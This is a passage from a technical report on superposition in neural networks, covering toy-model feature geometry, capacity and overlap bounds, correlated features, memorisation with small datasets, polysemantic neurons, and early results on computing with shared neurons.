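| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
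| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 4 |

Features the network ignores also form a cluster at 0. The average has a plateau at 1, but no features cluster there. When features are dense, nothing in the data favours the original features over mixtures of them, so the network can use its 30 dimensions to represent 30 mixtures instead.

Elhage and colleagues connect these shapes to the Thomson problem of placing a given number of electric charges on a sphere to minimise their energy. Suppose the network represents a fixed number of features with unit directions and no biases. When one feature is active, the error on that feature is the same for every arrangement, so the geometry affects only the false readings of the other features. Minimising these false readings means spreading points over a sphere, with an unusual energy function in which only positive overlaps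 between directions count.

The square antiprism looks like a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees. It solves the Thomson problem for eight charges, while the cube does not. Positive overlaps can explain why the network learns the antiprism rather than the cube. The squares of each corner's positive overlaps add up to 0.33 in a cube and to 0.26 in an antiprism of the same height (author's arithmetic), so the antiprism causes smaller false readings. Capacity cannot explain the result, since it is 3/8 for the corners of both shapes.

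The solution for five charges is a triangular bipyramid, which has three points around the equator and one at each pole. Five features in three dimensions have an average capacity of 3/5, but the plot has points at 2/3 and 1/2 rather than a cluster at 3/5, because a bipyramid combines a triangle in one plane with an antipodal pair along the perpendicular axis. Geometers call a combination of shapes in perpendicular subspaces a tegum product. Features in different parts of it do not interfere, which limits how many false signals can add up. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is why a 30-dimensional layer contains shapes of only one, two or three dimensions, and larger solutions may often be combinations of these small ones.

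These regular shapes depend on the features being alike. With five features in two dimensions and p = 0.05, the network forms a regular pentagon. Making one feature more common than the rest moves the other four directions away from it, and making it rarer moves them closer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapses into two antipodal pairs and the network drops the rare feature. The losses of the two arrangements cross at that point, so this is another first-order transition. Correlations between features also distort the shapes, as the next section describes.

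Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly specific to their model, and wrote that in some ways the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true". Later work on other models supports this suspicion.

### What full capacity implies about the arrangement

Scherlis and colleagues worked out every arrangement whose capacities add up to exactly m. In each, the features divide into blocks that occupy perpendicular subspaces. Within a block, the directions form a tight frame, meaning that their squared projections onto any line through the origin add up to the same total. A feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its direction, with a constant that can differ between blocks. As a direction in a block gets longer, it becomes more nearly perpendicular to the others, and when its capacity reaches 1 it separates into a block of its own.

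The triangle, the pentagon and the antipodal pair are all small blocks. But in the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, where the network computes a weighted sum of squares, the features that share dimensions always form one large block with no particular shape. In their explanation, a single large block can divide its capacity among features in any proportion, but this division also fixes the relative lengths of the directions. With many small blocks, the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number, but each block can be scaled separately. In the quadratic model the best lengths are proportional to capacity anyway, so a large block has no disadvantage. The reconstruction model seems to benefit from scaling blocks separately.

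Block size matters for interpreting a network. When the blocks are small, a suitable rotation gives neurons that each mix only a few features, but in a large block every neuron mixes many features under any rotation.

Ivanov and colleagues tested how close trained networks come to full capacity. They trained the reconstruction model 3,200 times with n = 1,024 equally important features, using 32 widths from 16 to 512, 50 levels of sparsity and two random seeds per combination. The total capacity was close to m in every run. They then proved that if the total is exactly m, every feature direction is an eigenvector of the frame operator F, so F scales it without changing its direction. Features with the same eigenvalue form a tight frame, and those with different eigenvalues are perpendicular.

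This largely restates the block structure of Scherlis and colleagues, but it gives a practical way to find the blocks. If three features form a triangle in one plane and two more form an antipodal pair along the perpendicular axis, all with unit directions, then F has the eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane and 2 along the axis. The reciprocals, 2/3 and 1/2, are the capacities of the features in each group. Renumbering the features reorders the rows and columns of WᵀW, which can hide the two groups, but it leaves F unchanged. The eigenvalues don't determine the shape, since a cube and a square antiprism both give 8/3, so Ivanov and colleagues also classify each group by the symmetries in the overlaps between its features.

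Near-full capacity is stronger evidence of an organised layer in the widest of these networks than in the narrowest, where random directions would also come close to filling the layer. Random unit directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so each of n random features has a capacity of about m/(m + n − 1). With 1,024 features, random directions would use about 99% of the capacity of a layer with 16 dimensions, but only 67% of one with 512 (author's arithmetic). Ivanov and colleagues also found small departures from full capacity when features were very sparse, with some directions spread over several eigenspaces. They have verified the condition only in toy models.

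### The least possible overlap

The overlaps between directions also have a lower limit. Suppose that all n directions have length 1 and that n is greater than m. The table of overlaps WᵀW then has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are non-zero, because W has only m rows. The sum of all the squared entries of the table equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and for m numbers with a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when they are equal. Each would then be n/m, so the squared entries add up to at least m(n/m)² = n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves

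Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m.

For five features in two dimensions, the lower bound on the total squared overlap is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The pentagon reaches this bound, since each feature's squared overlaps with the other four add up to 1.5, for a total of 7.5 across all five. In general, n unit directions in m dimensions reach the bound exactly when they form a tight frame, meaning that WWᵀ is n/m times the identity matrix.

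There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of features, and the largest squared overlap is at least as large as the average one. This gives the Welch bound:

max |Wᵢ·Wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

For the pentagon, the Welch bound is about 0.61, but the largest overlap is 0.81, so the pentagon doesn't reach the bound. Three directions at 120 degrees do reach their bound of 1/2. An equiangular tight frame is a tight frame whose overlaps all have the same size, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses one with three vectors as its example of features in superposition. When n is much larger than m, the Welch bound is about 1/√m.

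With 60 features in 30 dimensions, the smallest possible total of squared overlaps is 60. Thirty antipodal pairs reach this minimum, since each feature then has one overlap of −1 and no others. Spreading the same total evenly would give each feature 59 overlaps of about 0.13 in size (author's arithmetic). The total is the same either way, but the pairs work better with a ReLU because their overlaps are all negative and the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero.

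The bound on overlap also bounds the error of a linear readout. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, and the network reads each one along its own direction, the expected squared error is at least n(n − m)/m. Shi and colleagues show that a better linear readout reduces this minimum to n − m. In the pentagon, this means multiplying every reading by 2/5, which lowers the error from 7.5 to 3. This is no better than dropping three features, as the linear model of the previous section does.

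### Random directions are nearly as good

Since trained toy models come close to the smallest possible overlap, it is tempting to treat closeness to this floor as a sign that training has found an efficient arrangement. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that it is no such sign. They consider every linear readout that reports a feature's own value at full strength and measure the average squared interference that remains. The floor for this average is (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), the square of the Welch bound. With the best readout for a given set of directions, the ratio of the interference to the floor is

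R = m/(n(n − m)) × (Σᵢ 1/hᵢ − n),

where hᵢ is again the leverage of feature i. The leverages always add up to m, so R reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when they are all equal to m/n. Distance from the floor therefore measures only how unevenly the features share the layer.

Random directions share the layer's dimensions very evenly. In seven random sets, with between 4.5 and 85.3 times as many features as dimensions, R was between 1.0000 and 1.0005. An arrangement can reach the floor exactly and still be useless. If features 1 to m point along the m axes, and features m + 1 to 2m point along the same axes again, every leverage is 1/2 and R = 1, but no readout can tell whether feature 1 or feature m + 1 is active because their directions are identical. This arrangement also has a total capacity of m, so full capacity does not guarantee that features are readable either.

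Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 weight matrices from published models. Sixteen came from a language model and 24 from sparse autoencoders, which are wide networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units and so to estimate its feature directions. All 40 were further from the floor than random directions of the same shape, with R between 1.006 and 1.202. For one small language model, they compared autoencoders trained on the model with others trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy. The autoencoders trained on the copy had R between 1.004 and 1.007 and were closer to the floor in all ten pairs of layers. So in this model, the uneven leverage came from what the language model had learned, not from fitting an autoencoder.

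Borobia and colleagues found that R depended on the training loss in small networks with twice as many features as dimensions. At a width of 200, R was 1.0002 for networks trained on the fourth power of the error, 29.9 for networks trained on the squared error, and 1.005 for untrained networks, whose directions were random. They attribute the value of 29.9 to large differences in the lengths of the directions, which greatly increase R in this experiment.

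A more useful measure for separating trained from untrained networks was the smallest number of active features at which a linear threshold can no longer reliably detect some feature in the worst case. For networks trained on the fourth power of the error, this number was 4.5 at a width of 50 and 10.5 at a width of 400. For random directions, it was 3.2 and 8.9. The values are fractional because they come from an optimisation over mixtures of inputs. Training on the right loss improved the arrangement, but the advantage over random directions shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks got wider. Every network was trained for the same number of steps, so the widest may have been trained too little.

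### How many features can a layer hold?

None of the quantities described so far limits the number of features. Total capacity is at most m however many features the layer has, and the smallest possible overlap is above zero whenever n exceeds m. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers have called capacity, and papers often seem to contradict each other because they use different ones. Some of the seven describe the geometry of the directions, and others give the width needed to read features back or to compute new features from them, which a later section covers.

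The amount of information a layer can hold has no limit unless we specify a precision, because a single number with unlimited digits could encode any number of features. If each of a layer's m activations lies between −R and R, and values less than δ apart are indistinguishable, the layer has at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable states.

The most optimistic count of how many features fit comes from comparing directions in pairs. A space of m dimensions has room for only m exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) includes a short proof. If every coordinate of every direction is chosen at random to be +1/√m or −1/√m, the overlap between two directions is an average of m random signs, and its size exceeds μ with probability at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2). Adding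 this up over all pairs shows that there is a set of about exp(mμ²/4) directions with no overlap larger than μ. For μ = 0.2, that is about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and 485 million in 2,000 (author's arithmetic).

This does not mean that a layer could use 485 million features at once, because interference from active features adds up. If k features are active and each adds a false signal of up to μ to the reading of another feature, the total can reach kμ. Keeping the total below a tolerance ε requires overlaps below ε/k, and making the directions that close to perpendicular takes more dimensions. For a fixed ε, putting μ = ε/k into the random construction gives a sufficient width of order k² log n, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, n, but with the square of the number active at once.

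Garg and colleagues prove that no linear readout can do much better. They require one fixed linear map to recover every feature to within ε, on every input with at most k active features whose values lie between −1 and 1. This needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k) when n is large enough compared with k.

This is hard to prove because the direction used to read a feature need not be the feature's own direction. Suppose feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8), as in the first section's example of interference. Reading feature 1 along (1, −0.75) and feature 2 along (0, 1.25) recovers both exactly, because each readout direction is perpendicular to the other feature. Garg and colleagues construct large sets of readable features whose directions are almost parallel. Such sets need long vectors, because if all feature and readout directions have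 length 1 and the error is very small, each feature's direction must nearly coincide with its readout direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. In general, overlap between two feature directions does not prove that the readout fails.

The proof instead uses an n-by-n table of how strongly each readout direction responds to each feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most m. By a known theorem, a table with ones on its diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have a high rank, so if m is too small, some off-diagonal entry must be larger than ε/k. The same is true within any group of about n/(4k) features, so interfering pairs occur throughout the table. Turán's theorem, a result about the number of connections in a network of points, then implies that at least one readout responds by more than ε/k to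 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign. If those k features are fully active with values of the same sign, the responses add up to a false reading of more than ε for an absent feature.

A further theorem by Garg and colleagues shows that, for features that are either on or off, adding a bias and an activation function to the linear readout does not substantially change this limit. But classical results in compressed sensing show that a width of order k log(n/k) is enough if the readout can search for a sparse solution. From all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activations, the standard method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, including random ones, this method exactly recovers every list with at most k non-zero values. For a million features, raising k from 10 to 100 multiplies k² log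 n by 100 but k log(n/k) by only 8 (author's arithmetic). However, the next layer of a network cannot carry out such a search in one step.

The quadratic growth in width comes from requiring the readout to succeed on every possible input. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that a width of order k log n is enough for a linear readout if the set of active features is fixed and recovery only has to succeed with high probability. Random directions typically have overlaps of about 1/√m, with mixed signs. In the worst case, k overlaps have the same sign and add up to k/√m, but usually most of them cancel and the total is only about √(k/m). So m must grow with k² to keep the worst-case total small, but only with k to keep the usual total small. The trained networks of Guo, Liu and Gore fit the usual case, since the width at which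 they represented every feature was roughly proportional to the average number active. Training minimises average error, so inputs that almost never occur have little effect on what the network learns.

### A collision that no readout can undo

No readout can recover some combinations of features. In an example from Shi and colleagues, three features with non-negative values have unit directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only feature 1 is active, with value t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so recovery is exact.

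If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1 and feature 3 is absent, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU readout identifies the right features but halves their values. Searching for the non-negative list of feature values that gives the same activations with the smallest sum recovers (1, 1, 0) exactly. Because the three directions add up to zero, every other non-negative list that gives those activations has the form (1 + c, 1 + c, c) with c > 0, and therefore a larger sum.

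If all three features have the same nonzero value, their contributions cancel and the activations are zero, as they are when no feature is active, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs. Adding the same amount to all three features never changes the activations, so (1, 0.5, 0.5) looks identical to (0.5, 0, 0). If each feature is active independently with probability 0.1, all three are active on only one input in 1,000. The triangle is the most even arrangement of three directions in a plane and reaches the Welch bound, so a poor choice of angles does not cause the collision. Whether features can be recovered depends on which sums of directions coincide, and overlaps between pairs do not determine that.

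## What changes with correlated features, little data or spare neurons?

Most of the results so far come from networks with independent features, unlimited training data, and more features than dimensions. Correlation changes which features share a dimension and can make their overlap useful. A small training set leads a network to store whole examples instead of features. Some neurons represent several features even when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

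### Features that always or never occur together

Elhage and colleagues added correlation to their reconstruction model in two ways. In a correlated set, the features are either all active or all zero, but their values are independent when active. In an image classifier, fur, ears and eyes might form one such set, and windows and doors another. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

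The earlier calculation for two features in one dimension shows how much this matters. Suppose each feature is active with probability p = 0.1 and is then uniform between 0 and 1. The expected losses of three codes are as follows (author's arithmetic):

| Code | Never active together | Independent | Always active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated, W = [1, 0] | 0.0308 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
| Antipodal, W = [1, −1] | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.0333 |
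| Blended, W = [0.71, 0.71] | 0.0333 | 0.0308 | 0.0083 |

If two features never occur together, an antipodal pair represents them exactly however common they are, so the threshold of p < 4/7 for independent features no longer applies. If they always occur together, they cancel in the antipodal code every time they appear, and its loss is p/3, which is worse than dropping one of the features. The blended code, as in McGrath's "confused feature" regime, outputs the average of the two features. This is a poor guess when only one is active but a fairly good one when both are, so the blended code's loss falls to p/12 when they always occur together.

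When there was enough room, the trained networks gave correlated features perpendicular directions. With less room, they placed the directions close together, so that the features interfered positively rather than negatively. With less room still, they merged two correlated features a and b into their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between them. Anticorrelated features tended to interfere with each other, especially negatively.

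One experiment used six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, the two directions in each pair merged, until the network did the same thing as principal component analysis (PCA).

Another experiment used three hidden dimensions to represent six features, split into two correlated sets of three. Training often arranged the features as an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set. The three features within a set were therefore perpendicular to one another, and an input that activated only one set caused no interference. In a larger network with two correlated sets, the directions within each set were also nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks do the same, methods such as PCA might work on a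 narrow range of inputs even though the layer as a whole is in superposition.

### When overlap helps reconstruction

In all these examples, interference is at best harmless. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also be constructive, meaning that one active feature helps to reconstruct another.

In the simplest case of correlation, two features always have the same value. With W = [0.71, 0.71], the reading for feature 1 is 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂, which equals f₁. Feature 1 supplies half of the correct value, and interference from feature 2 supplies the other half.

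The same thing can happen with many features. Without a ReLU, the best WᵀW projects the data onto their top m principal components (after subtracting the average of each feature). If the data lie entirely within those m dimensions, the reconstruction is perfect, and the interference on feature i is

Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) fⱼ = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) fᵢ.

Interference from the other features therefore supplies exactly the part of a feature's value that its own direction does not. If twelve features vary in only two dimensions and have evenly spaced directions, each feature's own direction supplies 1/6 of its value and the other eleven features supply 5/6 (author's arithmetic).

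Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, because the directions overlap but a linear readout still recovers the features. The earlier minimum error of n − m for a linear readout does not apply here, because it assumed uncorrelated features. Feature capacities still add up to at most m, because that proof uses only W, but they no longer indicate how well a feature can be read. Each of the twelve features above has a capacity of 1/6, yet a linear readout recovers it exactly.

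This seems to conflict with the merged pairs of Elhage and colleagues, where PCA loses information. Prieto and colleagues explain that every principal component in those experiments accounts for a significant share of the variance, so dropping any of them makes the two features of a pair indistinguishable. Constructive interference works well when a few components account for most of the variance, as they often do in real data.

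Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours constructive interference because it can use smaller weights. To represent features separately and filter out interference with a ReLU, a network needs directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. For a projection onto m dimensions, they add up to m. With 10,000 features and 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 for separate features and 200 for the projection.

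To see when a network uses each strategy, Prieto and colleagues generated data with twelve features standing for the months. Each sample picked a month, added noise to its position on the calendar, and then switched on features at random, with higher probabilities for nearby months. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would. With six to ten, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension. Twelve features need at least six dimensions to form separate antipodal pairs, which may be why the change came at six. The antipodal pairs seen with independent features can therefore also form with correlated ones if the hidden layer is wide enough.

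### Word co-occurrence as a test case

Prieto and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on real text, in a setup they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word appears there and 0 otherwise. This gives about 1.6 million training samples with realistic correlations, while the researchers still know every true feature.

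With 200 hidden dimensions, the word directions formed clusters for categories such as sports and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay brought them back. Even poorly represented words, for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance, fell into meaningful clusters, probably because the network placed them along directions it used for more common, related words.

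The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. January shares passages with December and February more often than with August, and PCA on the data alone also gives a circle. No two months had perpendicular directions, but a linear readout explained 98% of their variance, so they were in linear superposition. The direction for "Christmas" was similar to those of the months it occurs with. Interference from "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", but when all twelve months were present, their contributions nearly cancelled and did not produce a false "Christmas".

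The word "Beatles" shows how constructive interference can work with a ReLU. The network could hardly reconstruct the word when it appeared alone, but in real passages the reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance. In 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading. But the network may miss a word in an unusual context.

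Prieto and colleagues counted how many words linear and nonlinear readouts could recover from a network with 800 dimensions, using a threshold of half the variance explained. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout. About 89% of the recovered words therefore depended on nonlinear filtering (this report's calculation). The threshold is lenient, since a linear readout explains half the variance of each feature even in an antipodal pair of independent features. In this network, constructive interference adds to the original account of superposition but does not replace it. Prieto and colleagues have no complete theory of when each mechanism dominates.

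A circle or a map in a layer's activations can also form for reasons unrelated to correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the inputs had no correlations to copy. A linear probe (a simple readout trained on the activations) recovered the coordinates of cities it had not seen, explaining 98% of their variance. Keeping only the two coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them reduced it to 22.4%. The map appeared because the task required coordinates. Comparing an arrangement with the co-occurrences in the data can help distinguish the two explanations, which matters for the similar circles of months that other researchers have found in language models.

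### Small training sets

The original toy models were trained on an unlimited supply of new examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead trained the reconstruction model on a fixed set of T examples. The model had n = 10,000 equally important features, each active with probability 0.001, so an example had ten active features on average. The researchers scaled every example to length 1 and used m = 2 hidden dimensions in most experiments.

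When the number of training examples, T, was small, the columns of W were scattered with no clear shape, but the hidden vectors of the training examples, h = Wx, formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network was storing each example as if it were a single feature.

This works because the examples barely overlap. Two of them share an active feature only about 1% of the time, and the network never receives two examples at once. Suppose T examples don't overlap at all and their hidden vectors are evenly spaced on a circle of radius r. When the network receives one example, that example gets a reading of r², its neighbours get r² cos(360°/T), and the rest get less. A suitable negative bias removes every reading except the correct one, which it reduces to r²(1 − cos(360°/T)). Choosing r to make this equal to 1 gives a perfect reconstruction. This requires an r² of about 1.4 for five examples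 and 46 for 30 (author's arithmetic). Henighan and colleagues note that two dimensions can hold any number of perpendicular examples if numerical precision is unlimited. In their trained networks, the hidden vectors were longest at around 30 examples.

When T, the number of training examples, was large, the network represented five of the 10,000 features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. The polygons of the earlier toy models therefore appear with both large and small training sets, but with little data their corners are training examples rather than features. A researcher who looked only at feature directions in a network trained on little data would miss its very simple structure.

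As the training set grew between the two regimes, the loss on new examples rose to a peak and then fell, a pattern machine learning researchers call double descent. The rise is surprising because more data should make memorisation less of a problem. Henighan and colleagues averaged the test loss over four random training sets at each size, so one unlucky set does not explain the peak.

The peak was small in their main experiment, at a loss of about 1.01. Since every input has length 1, a network that always output zero would have a loss of exactly 1. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, found the same regimes but much larger losses, up to 5,000. The dataset sizes also differed:

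| | Memorisation begins to break down | Network learns features |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | T ≈ 700 | T ≈ 5,000 |
| Jermyn's replication | T ≈ 100 | T ≈ 20,000 |

Neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could explain these differences. Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent when he used a tenth as many features and less sparsity, and when he changed the loss function or added a ReLU to the hidden layer. It therefore seems more certain that the transition occurs than where it occurs.

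Jermyn tested two explanations for when features appear. One was that the network switches to storing features because weight decay keeps the hidden vectors too short to store more examples. Stronger weight decay should then make features appear in smaller datasets, but it did not. The other was that each feature must occur several times, in different combinations, before the network can distinguish it from the others. In support of this explanation, networks with very different sparsities developed features once each feature had occurred roughly ten times, which takes about 10,000 examples at p = 0.001. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions.

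Henighan and colleagues also varied T and m together, training four networks for each combination. Adding data increased the test loss in some regions, and adding dimensions increased it in some, so the peak also occurred in layers with more or fewer than two dimensions. In networks with m = 4, longer training made the peak larger, and raising the weight decay from the usual 0.01 to 1.0 removed it.

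A network can store both examples and features if some examples are repeated. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn features, and included one of them five times. The network stored that example and four features, with the example replacing the fifth feature. When he repeated more than five different examples, it stored five of them and no features.

In real networks, training examples are easier to study than features because researchers know what the examples are. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, applied a version of feature capacity to the training examples of a digit classifier with 512 hidden units. Most examples had similar values, but a few, which tended to be strange-looking digits, had values almost 100 times as high. The network may have memorised them, though Olah described the evidence as far from conclusive.

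### Polysemantic neurons in a layer with room to spare

A rotation can make neurons polysemantic without any overlap between features, as an earlier example showed. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) identifies another cause, which it calls incidental polysemanticity. Random starting weights can assign two features to the same neuron by chance, and training can then strengthen this assignment even if other neurons are free.

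Their model resembles the reconstruction model, but it has at least as many hidden neurons as features, no biases, and a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Each input has exactly one active feature, with value 1. The loss is therefore

L = Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖₁,

where ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of feature i's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other two terms are the familiar feature benefit and interference.

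At first, each feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Feature benefit makes a weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight at the same constant rate. Leaving out constant factors, the two effects balance when the weight has size

λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²).

Weights above a threshold grow, and those below it shrink to zero. As the feature's vector approaches length 1, the threshold rises and more weights fall below it, until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start.

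Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the one with the larger weight keeps the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the interference is negative, and the output ReLU removes it. The loss then gives the network no reason to separate them, and the neuron becomes polysemantic. The probability of this for any given pair is 1/(2m), and there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

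n² / (4m).

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed with this formula. It predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest layer and four in the widest, which had 16 neurons per feature. The expected number falls below one only with more than 16,384 neurons (author's arithmetic).

Without the weight penalty, no individual neuron would be special, just as none is in the basic reconstruction model. Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity.

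The calculation depends heavily on features never being active together. If two features on the same neuron were active together, they would partly cancel, and training could then reduce the loss by moving one of them to a free neuron. In practice, unrelated features may occur together too rarely for this to matter much, but the experiments did not vary how often they did.

The two features that share a neuron point in opposite directions, so they overlap as much as any antipodal pair in the original toy model. They are in superposition by the definition used so far, even though the layer has enough dimensions to keep all its features perpendicular. Overlapping directions therefore do not prove that a layer is short of dimensions.

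Training the same network again from different starting weights may help identify incidental polysemanticity, because features that share a neuron by chance should usually have different partners the next time. Elhage and colleagues had considered using this comparison to detect polysemantic neurons in general, but pointed out that correlations strongly influence which features share dimensions, so the same groups may recur in every network. A group that recurs is thus unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights, but it could reflect either the data or a shortage of dimensions.

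In language models, a neuron can also look polysemantic because of how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when inputs about several concepts activate the same neuron, those inputs may share a word form. For example, a neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks might just be detecting the word "bank".

### Splitting neurons without adding weights

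If neurons perform badly because they handle too many features, dividing the same number of weights among more neurons should help. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a logical task with known features. The input has 32 true-or-false variables in eight groups of four, and the network must decide whether all four variables in at least one group are true. Each group, or clause, counts as one feature.

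The researchers trained a network with eight hidden neurons and then split each neuron into two. Each half received weights from a different half of the inputs, and the researchers removed the smallest weights where necessary to keep the number of non-zero weights the same. In one version, all four inputs of a clause stayed together. In another, they divided the inputs at random. They then continued training both versions and the original network:

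| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, 8 neurons | 78.7% |
| Random split, 16 neurons | 88.7% |
| Split by clause, 16 neurons | 99.4% |

The random split achieved about half of the improvement from splitting by clause (author's arithmetic), without using any information about the features. Splitting makes it much less likely that two whole clauses share a neuron. With a random split into α parts, a given part contains all eight inputs of two particular clauses with probability about 1/α⁸. There are α times as many neurons, so the expected number of such collisions falls by a factor of about α⁷, or 128 when α = 2.

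However, a random split can also separate the inputs of a single clause. If each of the eight neurons independently splits its 32 inputs into random halves, there is a 43% chance that no new neuron receives all four inputs of a given clause (author's arithmetic). This may partly explain why the random split did worse in such a small network. Kong and colleagues show that in a large enough network, each clause will probably still have a neuron that receives all its inputs.

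The extra neurons alone do not explain the improvement, because networks with the same numbers of neurons and non-zero weights generally did worse when their split neurons could share inputs. Splitting also increased feature capacity and made the neurons' weights less similar, and both changes were closely related to the gains in accuracy. Splitting usually helped most when the network had few neurons relative to the number of clauses.

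Kong and colleagues also found improvements on image classification, mostly using image features from a pretrained network. In these tests, random splits did about as well as splits based on groups of related inputs. This could mean reducing collisions matters more than assigning features correctly, or the grouping method may have failed to find the true features. The networks were small, and they have not tested the method on transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

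Kong and colleagues attribute the original network's poor result to clauses sharing neurons. But if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, eight neurons can solve the task perfectly, because each can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3) for one clause, which is 1 if all four variables are true and 0 otherwise. The network had a neuron for every clause, but training did not find this solution. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore weak evidence that a layer has too few dimensions. To establish that, a researcher would need to identify the features the layer represents, test whether they can be read from it, and show that they outnumber its dimensions.

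## Can a network compute with features that share dimensions?

A layer can compute more new features than it has neurons if the features are sparse and the readout tolerates some error. Researchers have proved this for logical tasks by choosing the weights themselves, and they have found a few small networks that learn to do it in training.

To store a feature, a layer only has to carry a value it receives in a form that a later readout can recover. Computing a feature requires more, because the layer has to produce a value that is not just a weighted sum of its inputs. For example, "in French and about sport" is the AND of two simpler features. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a neuron can compute their AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so the obvious design uses one neuron for each new feature. Computation in superposition means sharing neurons to compute more new features than there are neurons.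 Elhage and colleagues suggested that trained networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks. Such a simulation would need shared computation as well as shared storage, because the larger network also computes with its features.

### Absolute values

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea with a network that has to output the absolute value of every input feature. The features are usually zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1. The network is

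h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Unlike the basic reconstruction model, it has a ReLU on its hidden layer, and W₁ and W₂ can differ.

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution takes two neurons per feature, one for each sign. When features were dense, the network used such a pair for each of the most important features. As the features became sparser, neurons began to serve several features each.

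In one of the trained networks, Elhage and colleagues found a repeated pattern in which one neuron excites an unrelated output and another inhibits it. Suppose a neuron computes h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), then adds ½h₁ to output 1 and 2h₁ to output 2. If x₂ = −t is the only active feature, output 2 correctly receives t, and output 1 receives a false signal of only t/4. If x₁ = t is the only active feature, output 1 correctly receives t, but output 2 receives a false signal of 4t. The unequal weights move most of the interference onto output 2. Another neuron, which fires when x₁ is positive, subtracts at least 4t from output 2, and the output ReLU sets any negative result to zero.

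With equal weights and no inhibition, each feature would cause a false signal as large as the true one. The inhibition can erase the correct value of output 2 if x₁ and x₂ are both positive, but this is rare when features are sparse. The motif saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron is also used for other computations. Otherwise, two neurons could compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂) separately, with no interference.

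### Neurons with random sets of inputs

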